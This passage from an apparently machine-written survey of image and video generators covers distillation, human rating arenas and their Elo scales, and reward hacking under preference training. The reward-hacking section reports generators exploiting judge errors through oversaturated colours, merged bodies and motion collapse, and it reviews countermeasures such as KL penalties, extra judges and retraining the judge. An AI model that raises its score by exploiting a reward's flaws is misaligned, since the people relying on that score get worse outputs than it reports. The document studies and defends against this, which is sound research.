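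A student can also become more reliable by giving up variety. *Alice v1* (2026), which describes a distilled video generator, argues that the student learns to do consistently what its teacher does only occasionally. This assumes that the teacher's most probable clips are its best, which is plausible for hands, since most hands in the training data have five fingers. But the most probable composition may just be the most ordinary one. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) also attributes such gains to a shift towards the most probable outputs. It adds that, oddly, such a student eventually gets worse with more steps, because its results approach the teacher's. The tests by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation, since most students did better than their teachers on the first picture but worse over many.

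Larger gains need additional information, such as corrected captions, a reward or more teachers. Zhang and colleagues trained one 4-step student with several expert teachers, and it beat its 28-step base model on all six measures they reported.

A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. *LIFT and PLACE* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation into a very small face generator got worse as the teacher grew, although the generator could still learn from the largest teacher through a gentler method. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem with real photographs. Using them as the target for a 2-step student caused obvious artefacts because they were too far from what the student could produce, while using pictures from its 8-step teacher gave clean results.

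Copying a stronger model can explain how Bagel came close to GPT-4o on several tests, but not how GPT-4o became good enough to copy.

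## Human rating arenas, and how much progress preference training explains

We need a measure of how good the best generators are before we can tell how much preference training has contributed to them. The usual measure comes from public voting arenas, which place old and new models on one scale and so also show how much the field has improved.

### From a vote to a rating

*GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes an early arena for images and video. A visitor typed a prompt, and the site showed outputs from two randomly chosen models side by side, without naming the models. The visitor chose left, right, a tie or "both are bad". The vote didn't count if a model's identity was revealed beforehand.

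The votes become ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If model i has rating Rᵢ and model j has rating Rⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. One unit of Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 Elo points.

Chess players' ratings change after every game. A player rated 1200 should beat one rated 1100 about 64% of the time, so the higher-rated player might gain 3.6 points for a win and lose 6.4 for a loss. Updating after each game makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by fitting the ratings to all the votes at once, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

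The fit also compares models that voters have never seen side by side. Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%. Each gap is 147 points, so A should be 294 points above C and beat it about 84% of the time. This assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A is best at portraits and C at posters, A's actual win rate against C will depend on what people ask for.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate | Example |
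|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | Ideogram 4, after and before reward training |
| 69 | 60% | FLUX.2-dev, after and before reward training |
| 93 | 63% | Qwen-Image-2.0 for editing, after and before post-training |
| 242 | 80% | About the lead of GPT Image 2 at its launch |
| 419 | 92% | GPT Image 2.5 over DALL-E 3 |

A gap of 69 points is easy to detect with thousands of votes, but a visitor comparing the two versions of FLUX.2-dev once would still have a 40% chance of preferring the old one.

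### Why ratings from different dates and categories don't mix

Only differences between ratings mean anything, so every site has to fix the scale somewhere. The testing company Artificial Analysis does this by setting one model to exactly 1000. In August 2026, its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* set Seedance 1.5 pro to 1000 and rated Seedance 2.0 at 1191. By October, that leaderboard's successor, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, set Kling 3.0 to 1000 instead and rated Seedance 2.0 at 1121. Seedance 2.0's lead over Kling 3.0 had hardly changed, from 119 points to 121.

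The gaps between models sometimes change too. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rated GPT Image 2 at 1339 and both GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 at 1265. By late September, GPT Image 2 was at 1171, and GPT Image 1.5 led HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 by 85 points. Moving the fixed point can't explain the new gap. HiDream's rating may not have settled in June, when its model was new, or the voters or prompts may have changed.

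Categories also have separate scales. In June 2026, the video model HappyHorse-1.0 had 1211 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and 1357 on the board for silent clips. Because the scales differ, the lower score is not evidence that the model's sound makes it worse.

Arena, the largest of these sites, also keeps changing its rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it began removing duplicate image votes in January 2026 and filtering out vague prompts in February. In March it limited video votes to the person who wrote the prompt, and in October it started counting image votes from agent sessions. Scores have also shifted. OpenAI's leading model had 1264 points in mid-December on the *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) of LMArena, as the site was then called. The same model, evidently GPT-Image-1.5, had 1242 by the following June. This 22-point drop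 is as large as the smallest published gain from preference training, so a fair comparison must use scores from one snapshot and one category.

### Current standings

GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst ranked first in the Art category of Arena's text-to-image board on 29 November, with 1422 points (Arena, 2026). GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst was effectively tied with it at 1418. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 followed at 1376, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 at 1307 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 at 1274. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model from 2023, ranked 82nd of 88.

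Arena also reports that its highest-rated open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, has "86% of the frontier score". Such percentages are meaningless on this scale, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would turn 86% into about 92% without changing the gaps between models.

The September board from Artificial Analysis gives exact ratings for older models. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led it with 1195.

| Older model | Released | Rating | Gap to the leader | Leader's expected win rate |
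|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | 841 | 354 | 88% |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 | 321 | 86% |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | 419 | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 677 | 518 | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 455 | 740 | 99% |

These win rates are predictions from the whole network of votes, and few people will have voted on exactly these pairs. The long gaps still seem fairly solid, because two sites agree on one of them. In the Overall category of Arena (2026) on 3 June, OpenAI's top entry, GPT-Image-2, was 416 points above the company's lowest, which is almost certainly DALL-E 3. On the September board from Artificial Analysis, GPT-Image-2 is 395 points above DALL-E 3.

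Arena's text-to-video leaderboard from early September 2026 lists companies but not model names. Google had the top two entries, at 1515 and 1511. They are probably versions of Gemini Omni Flash, which *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* also reports in first place for generation. Alibaba, Black Forest Labs and SpaceXAI were within 24 points of the top. OpenAI's lowest entry, presumably the first Sora, scored 1069, and Genmo's scored 1006. Google's top entry should beat them about 93% and 95% of the time, respectively.

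On Artificial Analysis's October leaderboard for video clips with sound generated from a starting image, MiniMax H3 was rated 1140, and FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5 were each rated 1138. The top seven models were within 19 points of each other, and each rating was uncertain by at least 15 points, so no model had a clear lead. All the models on that leaderboard date from 2026.

### Arenas as datasets and targets

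Arenas were originally built to measure models, but their votes also serve as training data. The largest published example is the reward model that Ban and colleagues trained on more than five million Arena votes. They also took their training prompts from the site and tested the finished generators there. The 69-point gain is a real change in how Arena's visitors vote, but people with other tastes and prompts might have seen a smaller improvement, and the team reports no human votes from anywhere else.

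Companies also treat arena ranks as goals. Microsoft AI put its models' ranks in the titles of two announcements, *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) in May and *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) in August. The second reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version and describes the model as a step in building "our hill-climbing machine for image generation".

Using one site for all three purposes weakens it as a measure. If a company trains a model on an arena's votes and picks the version that scores best there, the model's next rating partly measures how well it has learned those voters' tastes. Arena also has a commercial stake in its leaderboards. It reports more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and annualized revenue of $100 million.

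### Who votes, and on what

Anyone can vote on Arena, so its voters are self-selected. The launch of GPT Image 2 suggests how much this could affect ratings. In late April 2026, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported that the model led the image board by over 240 points, the largest gap in the board's history. On 3 June, its lead over Google's best model was 115 points. Between those dates, Arena updated the rating to reflect its "full user base", so the early votes had probably come from a narrower group. If so, changing the voters changed the gap by more than preference training has in any published case.

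Arena results also depend on what people ask for. Before training, Ban and colleagues sorted about 10,000 Arena prompts by how much freedom they leave. About 31% were strict, 44% neutral and 24% open, such as "cat in red moccasins". The team had already removed very short prompts, so the raw mix is presumably more open. An open prompt like this one leaves little to check beyond whether the picture shows a cat in red moccasins, so the more attractive picture will usually win. A designer who needs a poster with four exact lines of text has other concerns, such as whether the text is correct.

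Visitors can also vote after only a glance. Random votes make the gaps between models look smaller than they are. Suppose one model would win 80% of careful votes, a gap of 241 points, but a fifth of voters choose at random. The model then wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of votes, and the measured gap is only 182 points. A shared habit, such as picking the brighter picture, does more damage because collecting more votes doesn't cancel it.

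The operators have responded to some of these problems. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. When it found that some of its text and document votes favoured the model on the left, it added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to account for that bias. Artificial Analysis now relies on "validated private evaluators" for its video ratings, apart from older public votes on silent clips. Using private evaluators should reduce careless voting, but it replaces a large crowd with a smaller group whose tastes may differ from the public's.

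### Private testing

The best-known criticism of arenas concerns chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models at Chatbot Arena, the text site that grew into today's Arena. It found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

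Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high, and readers won't see the other 26 scores if only that one is published.

Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. The site had silently retired 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement matters because a retired model's rating depends on old opponents and prompts. In one experiment, increasing the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

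Arena disputed much of this in a public reply. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the benefit fades as new votes arrive. It also said that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. It objected that the training experiment relied on ArenaHard, which has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the gain there is weak evidence of how people would vote. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived, and the site introduced a "preliminary" tag that September.

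Arena seems right about the size of the statistical effect. Its 11-point figure fits the calculation above, and new votes correct a lucky score. But they don't remove the advantage a company gains by using dozens of trials to learn what this crowd likes, since the crowd will go on liking it. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its product. Neither side measured the effect for images.

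### How much of the gap is preference training?

Four published comparisons give arena ratings before and after preference training. In the work by Ban and colleagues, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points, with an uncertainty of roughly 19, and Ideogram 4 gained about 20, with an uncertainty of roughly 14. Qwen-Image-2.0 gained 78 points for generation and 93 for editing, which is rated on a separate scale. The text-to-image gains therefore range from about 20 to 78 points, compared with a gap of 419 between DALL-E 3 and the top-rated model in September 2026.

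It might seem that several generations of preference training could add up to most of that gap. They mostly don't, because a new model usually starts from a new pre-training run and gets its own preference training. Let B be a model's rating before preference training and g the gain from it. Then

gap = (B_new + g_new) − (B_old + g_old) = (B_new − B_old) + (g_new − g_old)

Only the difference g_new − g_old, the newest model's gain from preference training minus DALL-E 3's, counts as progress from preference training. If DALL-E 3 gained nothing and the newest model gained between 20 and 78 points, preference training explains 5% to 19% of the gap. If the leading companies get twice the gain of the best published case, which is possible given their money and data, the share is about 37%. If DALL-E 3 did benefit, all these shares are too high.

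The published gains are imperfect estimates of g. They may be too high, because the Qwen figures include a final distillation stage, and Ban and colleagues added written criteria to their preference reward. With the preference reward alone, Gemini, used as the judge, chose the trained FLUX.2-dev over the original only 50.7% of the time. The gains may also be too low, because FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4 were finished products whose makers could already have used human preferences. Human taste also reaches a generator by other routes, such as aesthetic filters in pre-training or training on pictures from a model that people liked.

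Other causes of progress clearly have effects at least as large. The September board from Artificial Analysis contains several pairs of related models that make rough natural experiments:

| Pair of models | Main known difference | Ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, base and finished | Post-training | 902, 941 | 39 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, base and finished | Post-training | 793, 861 | 68 |
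| Z-Image, Base and Turbo | Distillation and reinforcement learning | 876, 941 | 65 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] base, 4B and 9B | Size | 793, 902 | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion XL and Playground v2.5 | Training data and recipe | 677, 776 | 99 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] and FLUX.2 [dev] | A whole generation | 841, 1000 | 159 |
| Cosmos3, plain and agentic | Extra steps around the generator | 986, 993 | 7 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0, two entries | Apparently only the hosting | 944, 985 | 41 |

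The post-training gaps are similar to the published gains, although distillation probably accounts for part of them. Going from four billion weights to nine makes a larger difference, 109 points. Playground v2.5 is 99 points ahead of Stable Diffusion XL. The two have the same architecture and size, but Jiang and colleagues note that Playground's makers trained it from scratch on their own data. Some of that lead may also reflect human preferences, since people can choose training data by taste.

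Model size does not fully explain Arena scores either. Ban and colleagues report that FLUX.2-dev has 32 billion weights and Ideogram 4 only 9.3 billion, yet Ideogram 4 was 71 points ahead before the extra training. Both use a language model or vision-language model to read the prompt, Mistral Small 3.1 in FLUX.2-dev and Qwen3-VL-8B in Ideogram 4. No pair of models on the leaderboard isolates the effect of these prompt-reading models or of better captions.

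Reasoning before drawing is even harder to assess. Duke University says GPT Image 2 plans the layout and checks the spelling before it draws, and credits this for the model's lead. That is plausible, especially since rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score on the hard puzzles of *GenOlympiad*. But the agentic version of Cosmos3 leads the plain one by only 7 points, which is within the margin of error. Perhaps planning makes little difference in the arena because most prompts there don't need it.

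HunyuanImage 3.0 shows why no single row should be read too closely. What appears to be the same model scores 41 points higher on Tencent's own cloud, possibly because of different settings or a step that rewrites the prompt. That difference is as large as some of the post-training gains.

The causes also depend on each other, so their shares needn't add up to 100%. A stronger base model gives preference training more to work with, and a large model that nobody had tuned to human taste might look less capable than it is. Arenas measure human preferences, which are what preference training optimizes for, so preference training would probably explain a smaller share of the progress on a test of whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for.

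A developer would have to run an ablation to measure how much preference training contributes to a leading model, which means training the model again without it. OpenAI, for example, could train GPT Image 2.5 without human preferences and enter both versions in the same arena. Neither OpenAI nor the other makers of the top closed models have published such a test. The estimate of 5% to 19% comes from models well below the top of the board, so applying it to the leaders is an extrapolation.

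## Reward hacking: when the score rises and the output gets worse

Training on a preference reward usually improves a generator at first. If training continues long enough, the score tends to keep rising while the pictures stop improving and eventually get worse. This is called reward hacking, and it happens when training raises the score by exploiting its errors instead of improving the pictures. The generator doesn't need to know anything about the judge, because training makes whatever scored well more common, and some pictures score well only because the judge overrates them.

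### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a score unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true quality. Almost no useful score meets this standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive, because only a score equivalent to true quality would pass, and sets two more practical conditions. The score has to be a reasonable one to begin with, since training on the opposite of what people want is simply a bad choice of score. There also has to be a threshold that true quality falls below. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the threshold as a formula:

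Q(generator that maximises the score) < Q(original generator)

Suppose Q, the average true quality, starts at 60 out of 100, rises to 70 halfway through training and ends at 65, while the score climbs throughout. This isn't hacking by the formula, because 65 is still better than 60, but the second half of the run is hacking by the looser definition. The looser definition is more useful to a developer, who would rather have the generator from the halfway point.

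Every judge misjudges some pictures. These ordinary errors do limited harm when developers only use the judge to rank finished generators. They become reward hacking when training makes a generator produce more of the kind of picture that the judge overrates.

Testing a generator on new prompts can reveal overfitting, because an overfitted generator scores worse on them than it did in training. The test does not reveal reward hacking if the judge stays the same, because a hacked generator scores well on new prompts too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting as a special case of optimizing a faulty measure, in which the measure is the score on a limited sample.

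A change of style is harder to classify. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) found that training on PickScore tends to add texture, while training on HPSv2 sharpens fine detail, light and shadow. It also reports that the higher-scoring pictures are not always better and often have too much detail. Some people may like the extra detail. The fair test is to show new people pictures from before and after training without saying which is which. If they prefer the later pictures, the style is an improvement, at least for them, but if they prefer the earlier ones, the judge's scores were wrong.

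### How training finds a judge's errors

Part of the trouble is plain noise. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus a random error. Pictures with high scores will then be partly good and partly lucky. If quality and error both follow bell curves, Gao and colleagues show that

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where V is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If the errors vary as much as the quality, a picture that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. That is disappointing, but it is still a gain. With this kind of error alone, quality would always rise with the score, so noise can't explain why it falls.

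Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to gaps in the judge's training data, which comes from existing generators. A judge that has learned to reward sharpness, for instance, may have had no examples of pictures so sharp that skin looks like bark. Training pushes the generator towards sharper pictures until they are unlike any the judge learned from, and the score keeps rising after people would have started to think the pictures were getting worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses the term "low-density regions" for kinds of output that were rare in the judge's training data.

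A frozen judge will score some unfamiliar pictures too high and others too low. Training reinforces the overrated ones and discards the underrated ones, so even errors that average out to zero steadily push the model toward pictures the judge overrates.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, measured this drift while training the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B on a frozen judge's scores. The judge scores compressed, partly noisy clips and shares its first layers with the generator. Over 1,000 updates, the average score for generated clips rose from 0.67 to 0.78, while the average for real clips barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.54. The generated clips also became more alike, as their spread in the judge's internal features, relative to that of real clips, fell from 1.16 to 0.74. In a larger sample, real and generated clips had almost completely separated, with only 1.3% of a clip's nearest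 neighbours coming from the other group.

The judge scored generated clips above real ones even before this training began, which was already a bad sign, and the training widened the gap.

Methods that use the judge's gradient may be especially vulnerable, since the gradient can push them directly toward outputs the judge overrates. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) reports that ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but their images matched the prompts much less closely and became much less varied.

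### How much optimisation a judge can take

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how the quality of written answers rises and then falls during optimisation. Because human votes are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised against a small model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as true quality.

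They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new and the original generator. One way to optimise is best-of-n, which makes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain in quality followed

R = d · (α − β·d) for best-of-n
R = d · (α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the early gain and β the later damage. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and at d = 4 the gain is down to 0.8. A d of 2.5 corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. The best-of-n formula was a real prediction, since the team chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000.

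Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. The team compared only two generator sizes, and the larger generator gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that language models over-optimise even without a reward model, when they train directly on recorded choices as Diffusion-DPO does for pictures. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

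Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed in training, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the second term is 7.6, so moving further than K = 7.6 from the original model can't raise the ceiling. With ten times as many comparisons, the second term is 9.9, and the ceiling rises by only 14%.

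Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with M by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. When the labels had no noise, the square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable quality. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than those percentages suggest. In practice, a developer should allow more optimisation as the data grows, but increase it only slowly.

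The Arena experiment, in which a huge increase in votes brought only a modest gain, is at least consistent with this. But none of these scaling studies used images, and all of them used a model in place of human voters. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a generator. The general shape of the curve probably applies to images too, but the numbers may not.

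### Saturated colours and merged bodies

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards for about 3,000 steps each and compared how each reward degraded the images. The rewards included HPS, a preference model; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt.

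| Training reward | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and aesthetic scores | Oversaturated colours, weaker match on objects and positions |
| Grounding DINO | Detector score | Simple scenes around one object, less variety and realism |
| ORM | ORM's own score | Much the same as with the detector |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both scores, more moderately | Colours still oversaturated and unrealistic |

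With HPS, even the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on each of the four rewards also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The detector's failure matters because detector scores look like verifiable rewards. A detector can correctly identify a tennis racket that nobody could play with. Training on its score therefore improves what it measures but does not prevent the rest of the picture from getting worse. Similarly, the exact path check in Wan-R1 did not cover the maze walls.

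To test whether the judges could have caught these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with visible artifacts and one without, for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs (53%), which is no better than chance. The LAION aesthetic predictor did so in 42% of pairs, and ImageReward, the best of the existing judges, in 68%. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

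The team then built an extra judge, ArtifactReward, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing the model's weights. The model answers whether a picture contains unintended artifacts, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "no". An automatic procedure used about 200 example pictures to improve the wording of the question. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher 80% of the time, though it had an advantage because the wording was tuned on similar pictures.

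Adding ArtifactReward to the training improved realism. On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as judge, the larger Janus-Pro had a realism score of 0.547 before training, 0.475 after training on HPS alone, and 0.661 after training on HPS and ArtifactReward together. Its aesthetic score was lower with both rewards than with HPS alone (0.582 compared with 0.653), probably because the colours were less vivid.

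The smaller Janus-Pro is a less clear case. Training on HPS alone raised its realism from 0.355 to 0.452 and also improved its match to the prompt, so a weak generator can gain a good deal from a faulty reward model. By the strict definition, HPS damaged the larger model on this benchmark but not the smaller one, even though the smaller one's pictures had obvious faults.

### Motion collapse

A video generator has few chances to make mistakes in a nearly still clip. Hands don't warp, faces don't drift, and every frame can be as sharp as a photograph. Many judges score such clips highly, so training on their scores can remove most of the movement. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) call this motion collapse in *GraftOOD*. They used three methods to train Wan2.1-1.3B with rewards from HPSv3, which scores single frames. The table also gives two measures not used in training: movement, calculated from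 how far pixels travel between frames, and VideoReward's motion-quality score.

| Generator | HPSv3 | Movement | VideoReward motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.70 | 48.6 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.7 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.2 | 0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.9 | 0.47 |

Methods that raised HPSv3 more also removed more movement. The motion-quality score, which should have fallen as movement decreased, rose in the two worst cases. When Fu and colleagues trained on that score directly, movement fell again.

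In the run by Su and colleagues, the frozen judge's score rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 updates while measured movement fell from 68 to 28. The subject became slightly more consistent from frame to frame, as it would in a clip where little happens. In another of their runs with a frozen judge, the clips kept their movement but picture quality fell from 67.9 to 60.0. A generator's hack can therefore differ from run to run.

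Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested reward scores without training a generator. They took clips that models had edited on instruction and made worse copies by holding every second frame, holding frames for longer, or freezing the whole clip. A typical combined reward, which adds up scores for matching the instruction, faithfulness to the source and smoothness, was highest for one of the worse copies in 97% of cases, and still in 62% without the smoothness term. VideoReward's motion-quality score was highest for a worse copy in 98% of cases.

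Unlike the judges, people clearly preferred the original clip. In 500 votes from 25 raters, it beat the mildly slowed copy 96% of the time and the more heavily slowed one 98% of the time. This is strong evidence that the judges were wrong, and that viewers did not simply prefer calm clips. Training an editing model on the combined reward then cut movement by 61%, while its measured match to the instruction improved. The same reward increased movement by 19% in a second model, so the collapse is common but not inevitable.

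Loss of movement doesn't always come from reward hacking. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *SHIFT* that generators which animate a starting image often lose movement during ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no reward. The usual training loss has no term that specifically preserves movement. A developer whose clips have slowed down should therefore compare them with clips from the model just before reinforcement learning, not only with clips from the pre-trained model.

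### Staying close to the original, and stopping early

The most common countermeasure is a penalty for moving away from the original model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) works out what a KL penalty of strength β guarantees if training reaches its optimum and the reward is either 0 or 1:

p(x) ≤ e^(1/β) · p₀(x)

Here p₀(x) is how often the original model makes picture x, and p(x) is how often the trained model does. With β = 0.5, no picture can become more than 7.4 times as common. If the original model makes a certain kind of fake once in 10,000 pictures, the trained one makes it at most 7.4 times in 10,000. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer limits how often that fake appears. The penalty limits good pictures in the same way, so a setting that reliably prevents hacking also prevents large improvements.

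Adding the penalty can have little effect on the score. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists a PickScore of 23.41 for Flow-GRPO without the penalty and 23.31 with it. The paper's own penalty, whose strength adapts during training, reduced a hack in which DiffusionNFT filled pictures with white backgrounds, while rewards stayed high.

But the penalty often only delays the damage. In the language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, it didn't improve true quality at a given distance from the original model, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Su and colleagues restrained their generator by continuing to train it on real clips. Without this training, its output blurred by step 15 and fell apart by step 100. The added training prevented this collapse, but the run in which movement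 fell from 68 to 28 also used it.

Stopping early only works if something other than the training score shows when to stop. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) tracked video generators throughout training. With VideoReward's scores as the reward, performance improved for a while before declining, so stopping before the decline would have kept the gains. With PickScore, performance fell far below the original model's early in training, so stopping early would have preserved little improvement.

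Any single stopping point also seems likely to be too late for some prompts and too early for others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, scored 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest achievable score varied a lot between prompts. They argue that pushing all prompts towards the same target causes hacking on those whose scores have little room to rise.

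### Several rewards at once

A second score can expose a hack that the first one misses. When Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on CLIP's score alone, that score rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while two preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. A natural response is to train on all the scores together, so that a hack that raises one score is penalized if it lowers another.

Combining judges helps only where they make different mistakes. HPS and Grounding DINO both missed structural faults, so using them together still produced bent rackets. In video, Fu and colleagues added a reward for measured movement to HPSv3, and movement still declined, but by less. Choi and colleagues made a similar addition, and movement rose above its original level. The relative weight of the rewards may explain the difference, and finding good weights takes many trial runs.

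Averages can also hide failures, so Ba and colleagues count how many individual pictures improve on every score at once. Their method sets a separate target for each prompt and uses GPT-4o to check for early signs of hacking. If it finds any, the method drops the responsible judge and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Even so, only 48% of the pictures improved on two scores together, and 17% on all four. People preferred the method's pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, so a picture can evidently get better overall while losing a little on some score.

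Another option is to add a judge for one known fault, as Hong and colleagues did for artifacts and Ban and colleagues did for garbled text that nobody had requested. Li and colleagues added one for movement. They found that their existing judge's internal features separated originals from frozen clips 96% of the time, but from mildly slowed clips only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. More training on the same input would probably not have been enough, so they gave the judge the difference between successive frames as an extra input and trained it to rank originals above both slowed clips and clips with random jitter. They included the jittered clips so that the judge would not simply reward more movement.

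The new judge never chose a slowed or frozen copy in the main test, and its scores still tracked human ratings of quality about as well as the combined reward did. Training on it increased movement by only 1% and 9% in two editing models. Its agreement with people was lower, at 77%, on clips with movement borrowed from another video, so the next hack may appear there.

Fu and colleagues used examples instead of designing another reward. For about a sixth of the prompts, they replaced four of the eight clips in each group with clips from stronger generators and trained the model to imitate them. The movement score recovered from 4.9 to 44.4, while HPSv3 fell only from 8.10 to 7.32. More examples restored more movement but lowered HPSv3 further. The movement score can also mislead, because a deforming body moves pixels too. A variant of the method scored 58.3, higher than the original model,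 but one of its clips showed a basketball player's body deforming.

### Retraining the judge

If hacking happens because the generator's outputs move away from the judge's training data, the obvious remedy is to keep collecting data and retraining the judge. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained judge, adds β · d · ln k to the final quality. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 5, a single round gives 3.4, and splitting it into four adds 0.2 × 5 × 1.39 ≈ 1.4. Retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar outputs but not the loss from noise.

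The calculation assumes that every new judge is as good as the last. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a generator that adapt to each other can settle on shared blind spots. Su and colleagues observed something like this when they kept updating the judge on the generator's latest clips. Movement rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, then collapsed to between 17 and 19. The scores for smoothness and consistency rose as the clips froze.

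A judge that learns only to tell real clips from generated ones measures how real a clip looks, not how good it is. Ye and colleagues accept this for movement because they reasonably assume that real videos move correctly. They also keep training the generator on real clips alongside the reward. Su and colleagues wanted to judge quality more broadly, so their full method, CoRe, also trains the judge to rank poor real clips below good ones. The judge gets ten updates for each update of the generator.

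CoRe also trains the generator to score as well as a good real clip for the same prompt, rather than as high as possible. Once the generator does, that part of the loss is zero and no longer pushes the score higher, which happened on 44% of the generator's updates. Another loss term brings the judge's internal features for generated clips closer to those for the real ones.

With all these parts, the movement score reached 86.7 after 600 steps and had not collapsed, and the overall VBench score rose from 83.96 to 84.92. Picture quality still fell from 67.9 to 64.4, and the subject became less consistent from frame to frame. Su and colleagues tested only one small generator, and their 600-step run may be too short to rule out a later collapse, since one of the simpler versions took 750 steps to freeze.

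CoRe needs no new human votes, and a full run takes about two hours on four GPUs. But it assumes that a good real clip is always better than a generated one, so its reward can't make the generator better than the real clips in its collection. ByteDance has people label clips from each stage of development, which avoids this limit but requires new human judgments every time the generator changes.

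## Specification: what votes leave out and whose taste they record

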